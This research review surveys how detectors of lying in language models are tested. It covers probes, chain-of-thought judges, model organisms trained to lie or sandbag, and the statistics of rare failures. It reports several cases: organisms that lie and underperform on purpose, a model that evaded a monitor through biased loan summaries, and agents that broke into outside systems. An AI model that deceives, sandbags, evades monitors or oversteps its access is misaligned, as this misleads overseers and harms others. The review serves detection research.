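Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors: the Apollo probe, a judge that reads the chain of thought, a version of the unrelated-questions classifier that uses probabilities, and a probe they designed, named Did-You-Lie. To apply Did-You-Lie, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and record the activations at the word "yes" or "no". The answer alone is a poor guide, because GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked it directly. The training examples for Did-You-Lie include models that lied about which country a city is in and then confessed, and others that lied and then denied it.

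To test the detectors on instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues wrote 64 prompts that ask for honesty and 64 that lead a model to lie through pressure, roleplay or a direct order. They combined these with trivia questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which gave about 5,000 answers. They tuned the detectors on separate prompts and questions of the same design.

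Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. There were large exceptions, however. For example, Did-You-Lie scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison, and 0.74 on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the least capable.

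The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on four older models that do not write out a chain of thought, and at least 0.74 on every other model. Those four were also among the weakest models, so the judge's improvement on stronger models partly reflects whether there was any reasoning to read.

The harder test used the 13 model organisms, which lie because of their training, without being told to. They are built on two closely related base models and have seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety and making deliberate mistakes in mathematics when the question is in English. Cooney and colleagues asked each organism about its hidden behaviour, which it denies, and about similar matters where it has nothing to hide. For example, the organism that treats every user as a woman was also asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The researchers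 refitted the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier to each organism, so the results do not come from moving a detector between models.

These are the medians they report:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
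| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Their separate figures for the two base models do not quite match these medians. On instructed lies, for instance, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 on one model and 0.84 on the other. The drop is large in both sets of figures.

The tests differ in two ways, because the organisms tell a different kind of lie and lie for a different reason. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues took a base model they had not trained to lie and made it behave like the gender organisms by giving it the written instruction behind them. On this model, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, which is about chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make both fail without any training to lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, so the training seems to have caused its loss of accuracy on the organisms. The researchers ran this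 comparison for only one of the three families of behaviour, and the others could differ.

The chain-of-thought judge reached a median of 0.82 on the organisms, the best result of the four but lower than its 0.97 and 0.95 on instructed lies from the two base models. The way Cooney and colleagues made the organisms favoured the judge. Because of doubts about whether earlier model organisms were lying at all, they discarded responses whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the organisms learned to write down the evidence the judge looks for. Nobody had told or trained the organisms to hide their reasoning, so 0.82 is weak evidence of how a judge would do against a model that hides it.

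### Lies about what a model knows

The gender organism lies by denying that it knows something, and probes have failed to detect this kind of lie elsewhere. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes its results and builds on them. On most of the datasets, probes made from instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance at a threshold that flags 1% of everyday answers.

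In the hardest dataset, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown under other conditions that it does. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Reversing the sign of every score would give 0.88, so the activations do contain information that separates lies from honest answers. But someone who didn't already know which answers were lies would have no reason to reverse the scores. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at the model's middle layer, it did well at ranking these lies above honest answers but flagged none of them at the usual threshold.

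A good ranking on this dataset may also have little to do with lying. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, whereas many of the honest answers are not. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 by checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations. A probe that responds to the words "I do not know" would score well here but flag honest admissions of ignorance elsewhere. The strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall was a language model that reads the transcript, but it could not detect these lies because the transcript does not show what the tested model knows.

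### Why one new dataset was easy and another hard

The best score in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* was 0.992 on one new dataset, AI Liar, but only 0.706 on the other, Roleplaying. The combined score of 0.722 mostly reflects Roleplaying, which supplied 742 of the 796 examples.

In AI Liar, as in the training data, an answer is deceptive only because of the information before it. In Roleplaying, both answers follow the same scenario, in which a character has a reason to lie, but only one is a lie. A probe that responded to signs of a deceptive situation but ignored the answer would do very well on AI Liar and no better than chance on Roleplaying. These probes scored 0.992 on AI Liar and 0.706 on Roleplaying, which suggests that they respond mostly to the situation and a little to the answer.

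Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 on the same Roleplaying data with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* suggests that its own 8-billion-parameter model was too small. Size probably explains only part of the 0.26 gap. The paper also cites a different probe, for high-stakes conversations, whose score rose only from 0.887 to 0.916 between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe scored slightly higher on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.89) than on Llama 3.3 70B (0.84).

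For the two other behaviours in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, detection also depended on how closely the new data resembled the training data. The probes for high-stakes conversations were trained on short artificial messages, and each lost between 0.20 and 0.28 in AUROC on real multi-turn conversations. The probes for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, were trained on claims about subjects such as cities and companies. The new test changed the subject to arithmetic but kept the same pattern of claim and reply, and the best probe's score fell only from 0.976 to 0.879.

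### Remedies proposed in 2026

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that no single probe will detect every kind of deception, and propose building one for each kind. They took 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and half-truths, from older research on human deception and wrote a pair of instructions for each. On ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers, the standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. Choosing the best new probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

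Natarajan and colleagues got that figure by picking the best probe for each dataset based on its score on the same data they used to report the result, a method that inflates results. They acknowledge this and call the figure a ceiling. When they instead chose one probe for all ten datasets, using a small set of answers that they then left out of the test, the average was 0.721. This is still not entirely a test on new data, because those answers came from three of the same ten datasets.

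Two further checks show that the ceiling is not just luck. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% for a random choice among 16. This rules out pure chance within a dataset but doesn't show how well that probe would work on another dataset. They also had a model produce new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception, having decided in advance which probe matched each kind. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, where a random ranking would give about 3. But the examples were again answers from a model following instructions, and a user would have to know which kind of deception to expect.

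In an independent test, Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the new instruction pairs and scored it on their own dataset of instructed lies from 31 models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. The dataset mixes many motives for lying, so it does not test how well a probe detects the one kind of deception it targets. The results show, however, that more varied instructions do not by themselves make a better general detector.

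Another remedy keeps the training data but restricts which directions in the activations the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on the Roleplaying data with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. Two came from a scenario in which the model trades on inside information and then misleads people about it, and the third contained deliberate failures on tests. They kept the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. A probe trained directly on the new data within these 100 directions scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information was present and ordinary training had put its weight on the wrong directions.

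To see how good a choice of directions could be, Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from each new dataset to search for the 8 to 15 that worked best. With this choice, the probe's AUROC reached 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on the deliberate failures, compared with 0.706 and 0.606 for the ordinary probe. Because the method needs labelled examples, it can't be used on an unknown kind of lie.

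Their practical version uses none. For each direction, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples, described the difference between the two groups, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions that received the top rating in two separate runs. Using these directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the deliberate failures. On the remaining dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to improve.

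This is a better test than one where the directions are selected using the test data, because the new datasets played no part in the selection. It is still small, covering one model and one training set, and two of its three new datasets share a scenario. Yoo and Skapars also used a layer that earlier work had chosen for its performance across datasets. If those datasets overlapped with theirs, the choice of layer was partly based on test data, though the ordinary probe would have had the same advantage. A gain would be most useful on deception very unlike the training data, but the method recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement there.

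### Directions from role-play

Mahadik and Skapars proposed another kind of detector, built without labelled lies. They had models play a set of deceptive characters and a set of honest ones, averaged the activations for each set, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. Because this direction isn't derived from a lie-detection dataset, it cannot fit the quirks of such a dataset. They reported that, on two small Llama models, these detectors generalized to new datasets better than ordinary probes did.

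Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction for Llama 3.3 70B and found that it had an AUROC of 0.148 on false denials of knowledge at the layer that Liars' Bench uses. The original deceptive characters all lie by controlling what they disclose, and none lies by claiming ignorance, so they added four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts. The new direction ranked lies across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset did for three of the benchmark's four models, but it failed on the fourth, a Qwen model.

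Al Zami and colleagues made the addition in response to a failure on one of the benchmark's datasets, so improvement on that dataset is not evidence from new data. In a check that few others have run, they also widened the original direction with characters drawn at random. The gain from their own characters was no larger than random additions could produce. Apart from the denials of knowledge, an ordinary probe trained on all the other datasets together scored 0.915, about the same as the role-play direction's 0.917.

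They then looked only at replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. On these identical replies, their main role-play directions did no better than random directions for either Llama or Qwen. The directions' earlier success on false denials had come largely from the wording of the denials.

To detect the knowledge itself, Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus, another language model, write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denial after each question and took the difference in average activations between the two sets as another direction, deciding in advance which end meant a lie. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The test questions were new, but the benchmark uses the same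 question format and exact denial that were used to build the direction, so this is a test on familiar phrasing.

Al Zami and colleagues committed to an outside test before seeing the result. The combined detector, which adds the two directions, would have come 16th out of 30 entries in an outside lie-detection competition, behind an ordinary trained probe. On Liars' Bench, they also set a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen to flag 1% of its honest answers. None of the six detectors they compared then caught half of the lies on any model, and the best caught 47%. Setting thresholds this way requires honest answers of the same kind as the lies, which are usually not available in practice.

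### Persona vectors and the effects of fine-tuning

Role-play directions are one of several methods that represent character traits as directions in activation space. Another is persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They proposed using these vectors to predict how fine-tuning (further training on new examples) will change a model's character, which would let developers reject harmful training data before using it.

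The Liars' Bench results measure whether a direction separates lies from honest answers in a finished model, so they do not test that proposal, which requires a persona vector to predict a change before it happens. To test it on new data, researchers would have to fix the vector and the predicted change before fine-tuning, and use traits, models and training examples not used to develop the method. Success on new examples of the same trait in the same model would be comparable to success on a random split.

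Such a test would be useful because Al Zami and colleagues found that related directions partly followed the wording of a reply. If persona vectors have the same weakness, fine-tuning that changed only a model's style could look like a change of character. Al Zami and colleagues use a control that would help to expose this. When a fine-tuned model lies, they also pass its text through the original model. If a direction gives the same result in both models, it is responding to the text and not to anything the fine-tuning changed.

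The other finding concerns steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, adding the difference-of-means direction for deception made the model more likely to say that a given conversation was deceptive, but had much less effect on the model's own replies. Another language model rated how deceptive those replies were from 1 to 10, and the average rating never moved by more than 1.4 points on the two new datasets. Each average covered only 24 replies, and nobody had checked the ratings against human judgement.

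Steering at one strength raised the sycophancy rating on new data from about 1 to 9.42, but it also made the replies much less coherent. A direction can therefore detect a trait well without being a good way to produce it. Predicting the effects of fine-tuning requires the direction and the trait to change together when training changes the model, but it doesn't require the direction to produce the trait. Neither detection scores nor steering experiments measure whether the two change together.

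## How can a detector be tested when nobody knows which models are misaligned?

To score a lie detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples, at least for the kind of deception that worries them most. This is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a safety test so that its developer will release it. To label such a case, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, and they can't observe either directly.

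Chughtai also worked on the Apollo probe, so he himself used some of the tests that Smith and colleagues criticise. Smith and colleagues don't claim that detectors will fail on strategic deception. A detector trained on simple lies might work well on it, but nobody can currently show that it does, and a developer would want evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's warning.

### Trained reflexes

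Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. Only the poker player deceives strategically, because she bluffs based on what she expects her opponent to believe. One way to tell the dog from the poker player is to change what the audience believes. If the owner is sceptical and the dog still whines, the whining is probably a learned habit.

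Some tests of lie detectors use models that give false answers but probably don't intend to deceive. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a response to the name, without any wish to mislead Alice. Other cases are harder to judge. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications, and another copy of it decided on them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this each time, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people less kindly. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further experiments could tell.

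A wrong label here can make a detector's score too high or too low. If habits and plans involve different processes inside the model, a perfect detector of planned deception would score lower because it would not flag the loan summaries, while a detector of the habit would score higher even though it might not detect planned deception at all.

### Role-play and obedience

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a large test of whether models lie under pressure, rather than whether they know the facts. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply as fiction, describing its own posture and gaze. The benchmark's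 rules count this as a lie, but the model may have been doing something closer to acting, and an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't lying.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the scenarios looked like instructions they would meet in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, found most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions written by real software developers. When asked who would write such a scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. The questions may have made the model suspicious, so its answers don't prove that it doubted the scenario while answering the President. The descriptions of posture are better evidence, because nobody had asked the model about realism at that point.

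The benchmark's labels also miss some lies. In another scenario, a visitor to a church with rodents asks whether the staff know about them. The model admitted that they did but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. The scoring procedure checks only one fixed statement, that the staff know, so it recorded the answer as honest. Such errors matter less when the benchmark is used for its original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, than when its scenarios are used to test lie detectors, as Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. The insider-trading scenario raises the same doubt about role-play, because it tells the model to act as a trading bot named Alpha. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and later Yoo and Skapars, tested probes on that scenario.

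Other apparent lies may be attempts to follow instructions. An early version of one dataset in Liars' Bench asked a question about viruses, stated that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which would defeat any attempt to deceive. The creators have since changed the dataset, but its labels have another problem. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to check the answers marked as correct in the data for Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with 34% of those answers in the examples labelled as lies and 13% in the examples labelled as honest. It makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks also found many errors in the underlying questions.

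### Instructions that change beliefs

Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume it holds in another. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept this identity under questioning and reverted only when given strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, Gemini reverted once the user told it to stop role-playing.

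Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed, so "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake. They rejected the possibility that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions because telling it to "pretend" had a different effect. That argument isn't decisive, because a merely obedient model could show the same difference, since an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end.

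Researchers can normally find out what a model believes by asking it in several ways and checking that the answers agree, but this may fail if the model lies consistently. They can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming it wants food or safety. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and a model that only converses takes no actions apart from producing text.

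### How UK researchers tried to verify a belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to build model organisms whose beliefs they could check. Their first check was to read the chain of thought. One organism treats every user as a woman, and when a user asks about gender, it writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female and should deny this.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the organism could have learned to recite the belief as a step before the denial. The instruction used to generate the training examples told the model to reason explicitly that it knew the user's gender, and the researchers then trained the organism on that reasoning. So they also gave the organism new tasks in which the user's gender matters but nobody asks about it. For instance, "I went" translates into French as "je suis allée" for a woman and "je suis allé" for a man.

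Gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B assumed the gender they were trained on in 60% of such tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. Even a fully consistent organism would not reach 100%, because some tasks can be done well without assuming a gender. An earlier organism from other researchers, trained to believe that its user is female, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The organism that makes deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English was more consistent than the gender organisms. It reasoned about underperforming in 94% of its responses to new questions.

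These results make a reflex tied to the training questions unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a general habit of writing for a woman, which would produce the same French endings. They also come from tasks other than the denial itself, so the written reasoning is still the main evidence about the moment of denial.

### The evidence behind earlier model organisms

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of model organisms that other researchers had released. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about.

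| Family | Trained behaviour | Evidence of a hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Performs badly unless given a password | Behaviour only |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Performs badly unless given a password, with other odd habits as distractions | Behaviour only |
| AuditBench | One of 14 hidden behaviours, with training against confession | Behaviour only |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The word never appeared in training, but the hints could be learned associations |
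| Secret Side Constraint | Follows a coded instruction but denies being able to read it | It obeys the instruction, perhaps without anything like a belief about it |
| Soft-Trigger | Performs badly when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | It responds to new phrases, but this could be a broader reflex |
| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender but denies knowing it | The assumption affects tasks that don't ask about gender |

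Sandbagging Auditing Games says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning underperforming on purpose. This becomes a problem when others use the same models to score lie detectors. It is not a fault in the original work, because most of the researchers who built these models wanted to test auditing methods, for which the behaviour may be enough.

Many of the organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary version three sets of questions about hidden goals and behaviours, and it falsely claimed to have them on 17% to 27% of the questions. On one of these sets, two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If an organism built on Llama denies having a hidden goal, the denial may be a mistake rather than a deliberate lie.

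Some of the strongest evidence of belief that Cooney and colleagues found is for a model whose weights are not public. Wang and colleagues describe how researchers trained this model, a version of Claude, on documents about 52 invented biases in the systems that score models during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which is hard to explain if it had only learned a separate habit for each bias.

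### A test set of catchable lies

To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test set built this way contains only lies that some method can catch. Suppose 100 models are lying, and 60 of them reveal it in their written reasoning. Researchers who verify beliefs by reading the reasoning can include only those 60. A judge that also reads the reasoning and catches 54 of them has a true positive rate of 90% on the test. If it catches none of the other 40, its rate across all 100 models is 54%, but researchers can't learn this from the test.

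The circularity does less harm when the detector can't use the evidence behind the labels. Cooney and colleagues labelled answers based on the model's reasoning, but the Apollo probe scores only the activations during the answer. Those activations still reflect the earlier reasoning, so the separation is incomplete. Models that reveal a lie in one way may also be easier to catch in other ways, though nobody knows how strong this tendency is. If it is strong, the test overstates how well every detector works.

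Smith and colleagues add that if labels are based only on the chain of thought, any deception that the model doesn't mention there is labeled honest. A detector that responded only to written statements about deceiving could then get a perfect score. Today's models mostly need written reasoning to carry out complicated plans, but later models may manage without it or learn to disguise it.

### Two standards for a detector

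What researchers need to know about a model to test a detector on it depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one moderately useful tool in an audit. Such a detector can respond to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically, because auditors have other ways to follow up a warning. To test it, researchers need models that demonstrably do something harmful, such as pursuing a hidden goal, but they don't need to establish what those models believe.

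Ideally, a detector would support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. These claims would be valuable because a bad action may be a one-time mistake, but a model that knows it has a harmful goal is likely to try again. Testing whether a detector can support such claims requires examples of lies where researchers have verified that the model believes what it said is false.

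It also requires an error rate that holds outside the test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the belief, and uses a detector that misses 30% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest denials. If the model denies the belief and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95), or 3.4%, which supports the claim of less than 5%. But if the detector misses 60% of this model's kind of lie, the chance is 6.6% and the claim fails.

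Cooney and colleagues give two reasons the miss rate could be higher in real use. A developer's full training process may push a model harder towards lies that are difficult to detect than a research team can. A model that recognises a test might also lie clumsily during it and carefully afterwards. They propose contests in which one team builds lying models, perhaps training them to evade the detector, and another team tries to catch them. Most detectors did poorly on lies that models had been trained to tell, so Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak hope plausible.

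### The case for optimism

Wang and colleagues recognise several of these difficulties but still think researchers can test lie detectors in practice. They count a statement as a lie if the model that made it believes it is false. By this definition, a model that is told to answer wrongly and names Toronto as the capital of France has lied, even though it has deceived no one. Researchers therefore need to establish only what the model believes, not why it made the statement.

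Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence for some models than for others. They trained one version of Claude to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of any cipher. It obeyed new instructions in the same cipher, so they conclude that it understood them. The evidence is weaker for a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. In simulated conversations, it said its wrong solutions were wrong 77% of the time, but it also said its correct solutions were wrong 40% of the time.

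They also trained their models to be honest, using material that didn't contain the facts the models had been misstating. This raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, so the models probably knew many of those facts already. This evidence of belief is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a chain of thought.

Smith and colleagues find the broader definition promising but expect the same problems to return. A model can say something false by reflex, with no belief behind it, and a line of fiction may not count as false at all. Wang and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think their own tests mostly avoid them. Even with this definition, good detectors have been hard to build. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. These detectors barely beat ones that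 relied on prompting alone when tested on new kinds of cases.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labelled lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, so each should win about half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and then wins clearly more often, the detector must be providing useful information, but that information might not be about lying. In the party game Werewolf, for example, the players with a secret role do most of the lying, so a detector of that role would help just as much. The rules also allow bluffing, so a bluff may be role-play rather than real deception.

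### Whether deception has a single mechanism

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) raises another doubt, which better labels would not remove. Smith also led the work on missing labels, so this is not an independent criticism. Calling a model deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas a probe reads patterns in activations. Detection would be easiest if one pattern corresponded to that description. This may be true of refusal, since researchers have found a direction in activations that reliably makes a model refuse a request.

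Other descriptions may have no such counterpart. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be described as knowing that one move is better than another, although no single part of it represents that fact. Angelou and Smith also use the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, and deception could likewise be a way of organising ordinary processes.

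If so, a probe could learn to recognise every familiar kind of deception and still miss a new kind. Probes that work on one kind of lie often fail on another, but narrow training data would explain this equally well. The doubt also applies mainly to detectors that read activations, because a judge that reads a written plan to deceive can flag it whether or not the plan has a single internal cause. Angelou and Smith suggest starting with simpler abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modelling what a user believes. Models use these abilities often enough for researchers to collect examples.

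### Real incidents as test cases

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody had trained these agents to misbehave for a study, so the incidents could provide real positive cases for testing detectors, which model organisms only imitate. Smith and colleagues had already recommended studying agents, because actions that contradict what someone says are the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent.

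However, the record of an incident shows what an agent did, not what it believed. An agent that broke into a system during a security exercise may have thought the system was part of the exercise. Even if it knew it had no permission, it did not lie unless it also hid or denied what it did. Smith and colleagues expect apparent deception outside the lab to be at least as hard to label as constructed examples, because it has more possible explanations.

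The incidents are therefore better suited to testing the weak hope, which requires only harmful behaviour. Researchers would also need records of the same agents doing similar work without breaking any rules. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognising the type of task. The incidents involve only a few models, and Cooney and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to generalise from a model caught misbehaving to its more capable successors. Companies can disclose only what somebody noticed, so this collection also leaves out whatever existing methods failed to catch.

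Nobody appears to have published a detector's score on these incidents. Outside researchers can't easily test a probe on them, because a probe needs the model's activations. The companies that own the models could run the recorded transcripts through the models again and report what their detectors flag.

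## How much can a few cases show about a rare behaviour?

A detector that catches all 13 lying models in a test could still miss one lying model in five elsewhere. If its true miss rate is p and the n cases are independent, it catches all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 21% for 13 cases. With more than about 20 cases, 3/n is a good approximation to this limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

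| Independent cases | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 7 | 35% | 52% |
| 13 | 21% | 32% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The 21% limit means that a detector with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 21%. Someone who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely would now be 95% sure that the true one was below 19%, which is nearly the same limit. Someone with good reason to expect failures should be less sure.

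### Thirteen models are fewer than 13 cases

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but the 13 model organisms of Cooney and colleagues are not. They come from seven designs. The researchers trained six of these into both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept the seventh in only one of them because the other version did not lie consistently. If a detector always gives the same result on both versions of a design, there are effectively only seven cases and the limit rises to 35%. Two of the seven designs are also mirror images, one treating every user as a woman and the other as a man. If success depends mostly on the base model, there are effectively only two cases and the limit is 78%.

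All 13 organisms also share a training recipe, in which Claude 4.7 Opus wrote the training questions and GPT-5.5 edited the answers. Together, they therefore provide only one example of how a model might come to lie.

In the earlier auditor example, an unflagged denial lowers the auditor's suspicion from 10% to below 5% only if the detector misses less than 45% of lies. A perfect record on 13 independent cases, or even seven, would support a miss rate that low, but a perfect record on two would not. The auditor's claim therefore depends on how similar the organisms are to each other, which nobody has measured.

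Collecting more answers from the same models helps only up to a point. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of answers, m is the number from each model, and ρ is the correlation between results on two answers from the same model. With 1,000 answers from each of 13 models and a correlation of 0.5, the 13,000 answers carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed the number of models divided by ρ, which is 26 here, so even a million answers from each model would barely raise it.

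Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained a classifier to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Each model has only one fairness gap, however many queries it answers, so they trained 1,650 small models to get enough examples. They also trained lie detectors, using up to 3,000 queries to each of four language models. Each reply has its own label, so more queries provide more examples, but these examples only show how those four models lie.

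### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company runs a detector on a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 contains a lie. The detector catches 73.2% of lies, the corrected figure for the Apollo probe on roleplay data, and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. It flags about 73 of the 100 lies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest conversations, so only about 0.7% of the conversations it flags contain a lie.

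The same detector is much more useful to an auditor who already suspects a model. If one in ten of that model's conversations contains a lie, 89% of the conversations the detector flags do. A second detector would also help in the first situation. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 35% of the conversations that both flagged would contain lies. But the two detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same conversations, so the true figure would probably be lower.

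The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0073%, or one in 13,700, for half the alarms to be real when lies are this rare. Verifying that rate takes about 41,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm, according to the zero-failure formula. Verifying a rate low enough for 90% of the alarms to be real takes about 368,000. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also make the detector miss more lies, so the actual requirements are stricter. The harmless cases must also resemble the conversations the detector will be used on.

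Anthropic carried out a search on this scale in 2026, scanning about 481 million transcripts after Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents only puts an upper limit of 53% on the share of such incidents the scan would miss. The real uncertainty is greater because the same outside partner had built all four exercises.

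### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Counting only failures discards information about how risky the passing queries are. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will usually pass a single test, as will one that never does, although the first is more dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in risk to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability.

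Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of eliciting harmful behaviour, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the group becomes ten times smaller. If that pattern continues, the probability will be at least 10⁻² for the most dangerous 0.01% and at least 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous 0.001%. The test can therefore be used to predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit harmful behaviour about one time in ten, even if no query did so during the test.

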